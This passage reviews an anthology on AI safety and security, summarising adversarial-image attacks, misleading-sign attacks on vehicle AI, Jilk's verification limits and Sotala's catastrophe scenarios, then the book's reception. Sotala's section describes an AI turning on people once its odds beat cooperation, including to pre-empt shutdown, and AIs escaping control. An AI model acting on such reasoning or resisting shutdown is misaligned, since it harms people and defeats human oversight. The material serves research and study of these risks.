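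The least-likely-class method was the most effective attack on image files but the least effective on printed images, because it relies on very fine changes, and printing or photographing destroys many of them. With ε at 4, the network classified 75.8 percent of the altered photos correctly, compared with 76.8 percent of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect. The fast method's coarser changes survived better.

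A real attacker could also choose which images to use, so in a second round the researchers used only images that the network labelled correctly when clean and got wrong, with high confidence, when altered. With the fast method, the network then labelled only 5.1 percent of the photos of altered images correctly. This selection did not help the other two methods, probably because a very confident mistake often depends on details too fine for the camera to capture.

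The attackers in these tests knew everything about the network. Kurakin and colleagues also fooled a phone app that used a different model, as a demonstration, without measuring how often it worked. They took their photos in normal indoor light, with the camera pointing almost straight at the page. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, notes that nobody had tested these prints under more extreme changes of angle and distance.

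*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a similar test with six printed images and 113 photos. Printing wiped out the ordinary changes, including those made by the fast method. When the attackers allowed for the effects of printing in advance, accuracy often fell to zero. Since then, models that can read have made a cruder attack possible, so attackers no longer always need to hide their changes. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) used misleading text on signs to steer AI systems that control drones and vehicles.

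### Jilk on verification

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) proves a theorem about what people can check in advance, whereas Yampolskiy does not prove his "Fundamental Theorem of Security". Jilk's theorem does not imply that any particular system will fail.

Jilk describes an agent as a program that acts, receives an input, and acts again. The record of its actions and inputs is called a history. A set of rules sorts all possible histories into Good and Bad. Jilk assumes that some histories are Bad, and that an agent with a Good history always has a Good action available. Verifying an agent means establishing that it will choose a Good action after every Good history, whatever inputs it receives.

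The theorem is that no computer program can do this for every possible agent. It follows directly from Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general procedure can decide a property of what programs compute if only some programs have it. Always behaving well under the rules is such a property, because some agents do and others do not.

Suppose, for example, that the only rule is never to press a red button. For any computer program *M*, one could build an agent that runs *M* for one step before its first action, two steps before its second, and so on. The agent presses the button if *M* has finished and otherwise does nothing, so it obeys the rule forever if and only if *M* never finishes. A verifier that could always tell whether an agent will obey the rule could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

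Jilk calls the result "unsurprising" and says others had mentioned it without proof. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all agents, but people can still prove things about a particular agent. For example, an agent that never acts is easy to check against the red-button rule. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

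Proofs for particular agents are possible but take a lot of work. Developers would need a new proof each time they changed the code, and a proof for an agent that learns would have to cover every history of inputs it might learn from. Jilk considers an easier solution, a "deontological governor", a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks the rules. Developers could verify the governor once and keep it while the agent changed. For this to work, a computer would have to be able to apply the rules, and the rules would have to forbid the agent to tamper with the governor. It is also hard to write rules that cover the creation of new agents.

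Jilk's most important objection, which does not depend on the theorem, is that people care about what happens in the world, and a proof about a program's outputs does not establish what those outputs will cause. A rule such as "never kill a human" needs a definition of killing, but a list of forbidden methods will always be incomplete, and a ban on causing death leaves open what counts as a cause. He concludes that researchers should stop using words such as "guarantee" about the safety of general AI, though he still thinks they can make good outcomes more likely.

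Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, derive the same limit from Rice's theorem. They propose to avoid it by building AI systems from operations already proved safe, instead of testing arbitrary systems afterwards. This addresses the problem of checking programs, but people would still have to define what counts as safe in the world.

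### Sotala on routes to catastrophe

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala argues that there are many routes to an AI disaster, and that any one of them would be enough. He is responding to a common criticism of AI risk. Many accounts describe a single chain of events, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, so a critic who finds one unlikely link can dismiss the whole danger.

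The difference can be large. If a catastrophe needs five independent steps, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five happening is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. If there are five independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one leading there is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and Sotala does not estimate the chance of each route.

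The second result depends heavily on the routes being independent. If all five rely on the same condition, so that they always succeed or fail together, the total stays at 10 percent. The size of each chance matters just as much, since five independent routes at 1 percent each give a total of only about 5 percent. A long list of routes is therefore a reason not to dismiss the risk just because one route is unlikely, but it does not show that the risk is high.

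Sotala builds on an earlier model by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, in which a catastrophe occurs only if an AI becomes capable enough to cause one and its actions are unsafe. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish translation of the chapter, says that the chapter covers only the first condition, so the many routes it describes all lead to sufficient capability. If the chance of sufficient capability were 41 percent and the chance of unsafe actions, given that capability, were 50 percent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 20 percent.

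Sotala widens the first condition in several ways. Nick Bostrom had defined a decisive strategic advantage as one that lets an AI achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk of ten million deaths or more. For example, an AI could cause a catastrophe without dominating the world if it killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process.

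In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala writes that an AI might be able to do this without being superintelligent, if it were skilled enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It would not have to escape either, because its owners might release it for profit or follow its advice so faithfully that it was in control in practice. As evidence that firms accept such risks, he points to automated trading, which continued after a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012.

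He also asks when an AI would turn against people. In a simple model that he takes from Carl Shulman, an AI attacks if

*P* × *U*(success) + (1 − *P*) × *U*(failure) > *U*(cooperation),

where *P* is its estimated chance of success and *U* is the value it expects from each outcome. Suppose success is worth 100, failure 0 and cooperation 20. The AI then attacks only if it thinks its chance is above 20 percent. If it expects people to shut it down soon anyway, cooperation may be worth only 5, and a chance just above 5 percent is enough. An AI that fears a stronger rival could make the same calculation. Sotala therefore thinks that weak systems might attack early, with little hope of winning, and do great damage before people stopped them.

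Recent work supports his decision to look beyond world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that any single step in capability would give a decisive advantage over competitors who are only slightly behind, although it is mainly about competition between countries. Bales (2025) says his own account of AI catastrophe and a related one by Kasirzadeh draw on different evidence, and that this strengthens the case for taking a family of threat models seriously.

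## How the anthology was received

At least five people with no apparent role in the anthology reviewed it, as did one contributor. The two most detailed reviews appeared online within months of publication.

### The reviewers

Häggström refers his readers to Michaël Trazzi, who had read every chapter and reviewed the book on the forum LessWrong in 2018. Trazzi wanted a comprehensive view of the field. He reviews the book as a learner and often judges chapters by their clarity.

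Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a review of the anthology in December 2018. He ranks the chapters by how much they help with the largest risks from AI, and skips some that he thinks matter less. He had read unpublished work by Drexler, whose approach he favours, and he judges some of the other chapters by it.

Andro Pavuna reviewed the book in Croatian for the journal *Međunarodne studije* ("International Studies"). The issue is dated 2019, but Pavuna mentions the pandemic, so he must have finished the review later. His doctoral thesis was about the threat mass data collection poses to democracy, and he reads the book with politics in mind.

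The publisher's page includes excerpts from two more reviews. One is from the journal *International Affairs* (May 2019), and the publisher does not name the reviewer. The other is by J. Beidler, an emeritus academic at the University of Scranton, who calls the book a comprehensive look at an emerging field. The publisher chose both excerpts, so they may omit any criticism in the full reviews.

The same page has three endorsements, which are weaker evidence. Jacek Zurada calls the book "skillfully edited" and says Yampolskiy is his colleague at Louisville. Nikola Danaylov, an author of interviews about the future, compares Yampolskiy to the hero of the *Terminator* films and does not discuss any chapter. The third is by Häggström, who wrote Chapter 14. The publisher introduces him as a professor of mathematical statistics and does not mention his chapter.

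Häggström is more open on his own blog, where he declares a "vested interest", says he has not read every chapter in detail, and admits that the quality is uneven. He still predicts that the book will quickly become essential reading. Three of the chapters he finds most interesting, by Miller, Sotala and Torres, were topics at a research programme he ran with Anders Sandberg in 2017.

### Disagreements about the chapters

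McCluskey thinks Drexler's chapter is probably the most important in the book, but "frustratingly cryptic". Trazzi also found it hard to follow, and the two reviewers took different main ideas from it. Trazzi reads it as describing a way to distil intelligence into a program with a short description. McCluskey finds hints in it of how to build powerful AI from fairly specialised parts, without the long-range goals that would make it dangerous. He thinks this approach is worth trying even if it has only a 50 percent chance of reaching human-level AI, because the attempt carries little risk.

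The reviewers disagree most about the chapter by Torres, who argues that a friendly superintelligence should govern the world because ordinary people may soon be able to build weapons that could end humanity. Trazzi writes that the chapter changed his beliefs about rule by an "enlightened despot". McCluskey objects that Torres greatly overstates the danger by treating each malicious person's chance of getting such a weapon as independent of everyone else's.

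As with Sotala's routes to catastrophe, the total depends heavily on independence. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a million people would use such a weapon and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one person succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

But everyone's chance of success may depend on the same fact, such as whether the weapon is easy to make. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it is easy. If so, each person's chance is ten in a million; otherwise, nobody can make it. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 10 percent. McCluskey's objection therefore greatly lowers the estimated risk, though a 10 percent chance of extinction would still be alarming. He also doubts that a ruling AI would be as wise and stable as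 Torres imagines.

Pavuna objects that most of the book contradicts Torres's idea. Bekdash's chapter certainly does, since he wants laws that limit how much influence any AI has on the world. The chapters on how hard it is to control a superintelligence don't. Torres asks people in his subtitle to prioritise the control problem, so he agrees that they would have to solve it first.

Trazzi and McCluskey doubt that Prasad's chapter on voting belongs in the book. Trazzi thinks it reads like an article on AI ethics that Prasad adapted for the book. McCluskey expects that a superintelligence would rarely need votes because it could directly estimate how much each person would gain from each option. But Prasad also asks whose values should count, including those of people who cannot speak for themselves, and how to measure those values. An AI cannot add up everyone's gains until someone has answered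 those questions, so at least that part of the chapter is relevant. Pavuna cites Prasad with approval for arguing that AI designers need more education in ethics, economics and political philosophy.

Trazzi and McCluskey also differ on several other chapters.

| Chapter | Trazzi | McCluskey |
|---|---|---|
| Bekdash, on rules for AI | Concrete and ambitious | Far too optimistic about enforcing the rules |
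| Häggström, on an AI that only answers questions | Very clear, with mathematics that is easy to follow | Too concerned with hidden messages in the answers |
| Miller, on "addictions" | Convincing | Important only under "fairly bizarre assumptions" |
| Portugal and colleagues, on robot software | Showed him how important robot security is | Covers fairly routine risks |
| Chessen, on propaganda | Insightful, but too focused on the short term | A real worry, with uninspired policy advice |

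Much of this comes from their different standards. A chapter on encrypting a robot's messages can teach a newcomer something useful without addressing superintelligence. McCluskey asks why that chapter is in the book, which is a little unfair because the title includes "Security".

Chessen's chapter received the widest praise. Häggström found it the most striking of the reprinted texts that were new to him, and Pavuna considered it the most relevant chapter in Part I for political scientists.

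### Whether the book holds together

McCluskey's main criticism is that the "Responses of Scholars" in Part II do not respond to the "Concerns of Luminaries" in Part I. He sees little sign that many contributors knew what the others had written. He finds a modest cluster of contributors who agree with Bostrom enough to share a scientific paradigm, but says half the papers show almost no agreement about what the subject is.

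The order of the chapters supports him. McCluskey guesses that they run mainly by date of writing, which is true of Part I, but Part II is alphabetical by first author, from Bekdash to Warwick. Neither order pairs responses with concerns. Some chapters do answer people outside the book. Warwick replies to Roger Penrose, and Sotala builds on a model by Barrett and Baum.

Still, a few of the new chapters return to subjects from Part I. Kuznetsov and colleagues classify attacks of the kind that Kurakin and colleagues tested. Trazzi found Herd and colleagues' chapter on changing goals a bit redundant after those by Omohundro and Soares. Pavuna contrasts Kurzweil, who expects defences to develop alongside new dangers, with Walker, who argues that people always use a new weapon on someone before anyone has a defence against it. These overlaps narrow the criticism, but they do not show that the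 contributors were replying to one another.

Trazzi enjoyed seeing later chapters cite earlier ones in Part I, where Kurzweil answers Joy, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite Omohundro. Those links already existed when Yampolskiy collected the texts, so they are a reason to praise his selection, but they don't answer McCluskey's criticism of Part II.

The reviewer for *International Affairs* calls the chapters "well integrated" and writes that readers can take them in any order even though they "speak to each other". The reviewer also says the book has three themes, "security, artificial intelligence and safety", but neither of its two parts is devoted to any one of them. The published excerpt gives no example of chapters that connect, so it does little to answer McCluskey's criticism.

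Pavuna agrees with McCluskey that the chapters in Part II are unconnected, but he minds it less because readers can choose the ones that interest them. He praises Yampolskiy for boldly including so many people from the social sciences and humanities, though he finds it unclear which disciplines belong in the field. He notes that few authors discuss how likely or how near superintelligence is, and that their estimates range from 2020 to several centuries away.

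Breadth and coherence are different qualities, so both men can be right. The publisher advertises the chapters as self-contained. The drawback is that readers have to settle the disagreements between chapters themselves. For example, Omohundro and Drexler disagree about which drives a very capable system would have, but the anthology includes no exchange between them.

The reviewers also disagree on who should read the book. Pavuna thinks its main aim is to introduce the field to the wider public, while Beidler recommends it to specialists. Trazzi found Jilk's chapter too technical for non-experts and Brin's too superficial, which suggests that neither group will find every chapter suitable.

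### The claim to be first

The publisher describes the anthology as the first edited volume on the challenges of building safe and secure advanced AI. At least three earlier collections covered many of the same topics, and Yampolskiy contributed to all of them.

The earliest is *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2013, copyright 2012). It covers the "singularity", a possible period of runaway technological change that superintelligent machines might cause. One of its editors, Eric Steinhart, lists the chapters in *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Five of them form a part called "Concerns about artificial superintelligence", with contributions from Yampolskiy, Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Miller, who all also appear in the 2018 anthology.

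One of the five chapters is about giving an AI human values. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published* (2013), the chapter argues that these values are complex and hard to specify, and recommends building on theories of what people would want under ideal conditions. Unlike the anthology, the book also includes replies by named critics, with at least one for 17 of the 19 chapters after the introduction. But only part of the book is about making AI safe, so the publisher could fairly say that it was not dedicated to the subject.

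That defence does not work for the second collection. In *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2016) writes, "This is the first edited volume on the risks of AI." The book grew out of a conference and a 2014 journal issue, whose papers had about 20,000 downloads from the journal's site in a year. Müller groups five of its chapters as proposals for safer and more ethical general AI. In another chapter, Omohundro calls for mathematical proofs that systems are safe.

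CRC Press also published *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which it advertised as "the first volume of collected chapters dedicated to examining the risks of AI", so it made nearly the same claim for two books within three years. A listing for Müller's 2020 paperback uses the more modest phrase "one of the first books".

Yampolskiy edited the third, *The Technological Singularity* (2017), with Callaghan, Miller and colleagues. Its first part covers risks and responses in two chapters he wrote with Sotala. The book also includes a technical research agenda by Soares and Benya Fallenstein.

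The publisher makes a narrower version of the claim in the WorldCat library catalogue, saying that no similar book concentrates on the technical side of the research from a computer science perspective, and that competing books take a philosophical view for general readers. The entry says the book "would be the first", so the text may come from a proposal written before the book existed. It describes the finished book poorly, since only six of the 28 chapters are formal or engineering work and the first is an essay from *Wired* magazine. Müller's collection also had technical chapters, such as Ben Goertzel's design for an AI that improves itself while keeping its original goals.

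The anthology may at least have been the first book to put work on superintelligence next to ordinary security research on existing systems, such as Kurakin and colleagues' work on printed images and Portugal and colleagues' work on robot software. None of the three earlier books did this.

### Later use

The evidence is too thin to show whether people have used the book a little or a lot since 2018. The reprinted half is harder to judge because most of its texts were already available online and some were already influential, so citations of them are almost no evidence that people used the anthology. Häggström, for example, had based part of his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* on the papers by Omohundro and Tegmark. Later researchers who tested printed adversarial images were following up Kurakin and colleagues' original paper.

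The 17 new chapters would be a better test, but there is no reliable count of their citations. The clearest sign of later interest is that Sotala's chapter appeared in Polish in 2024. Some use of the chapters may be hard to trace to the book, since Jilk and Torres both put versions of theirs online. In 2025, Melo and colleagues reached the same limit as Jilk, but that does not show that they relied on his chapter.

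There is even less evidence from 2025 and 2026 of how the anthology was received. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites at least two of Yampolskiy's earlier papers, one on confining a dangerous AI and one on why machine ethics is the wrong approach. Both came out years before the anthology, so the citations show continuing interest in his work but not in the book.

There is no good evidence on whether the anthology appears on course reading lists. Teachers now have books written for courses, such as the Center for AI Safety's textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which has its own online course. It starts with how current AI systems work, then covers the risks and how society can manage them. The anthology was not organised for teaching in that way, although individual chapters could still be useful in a course.
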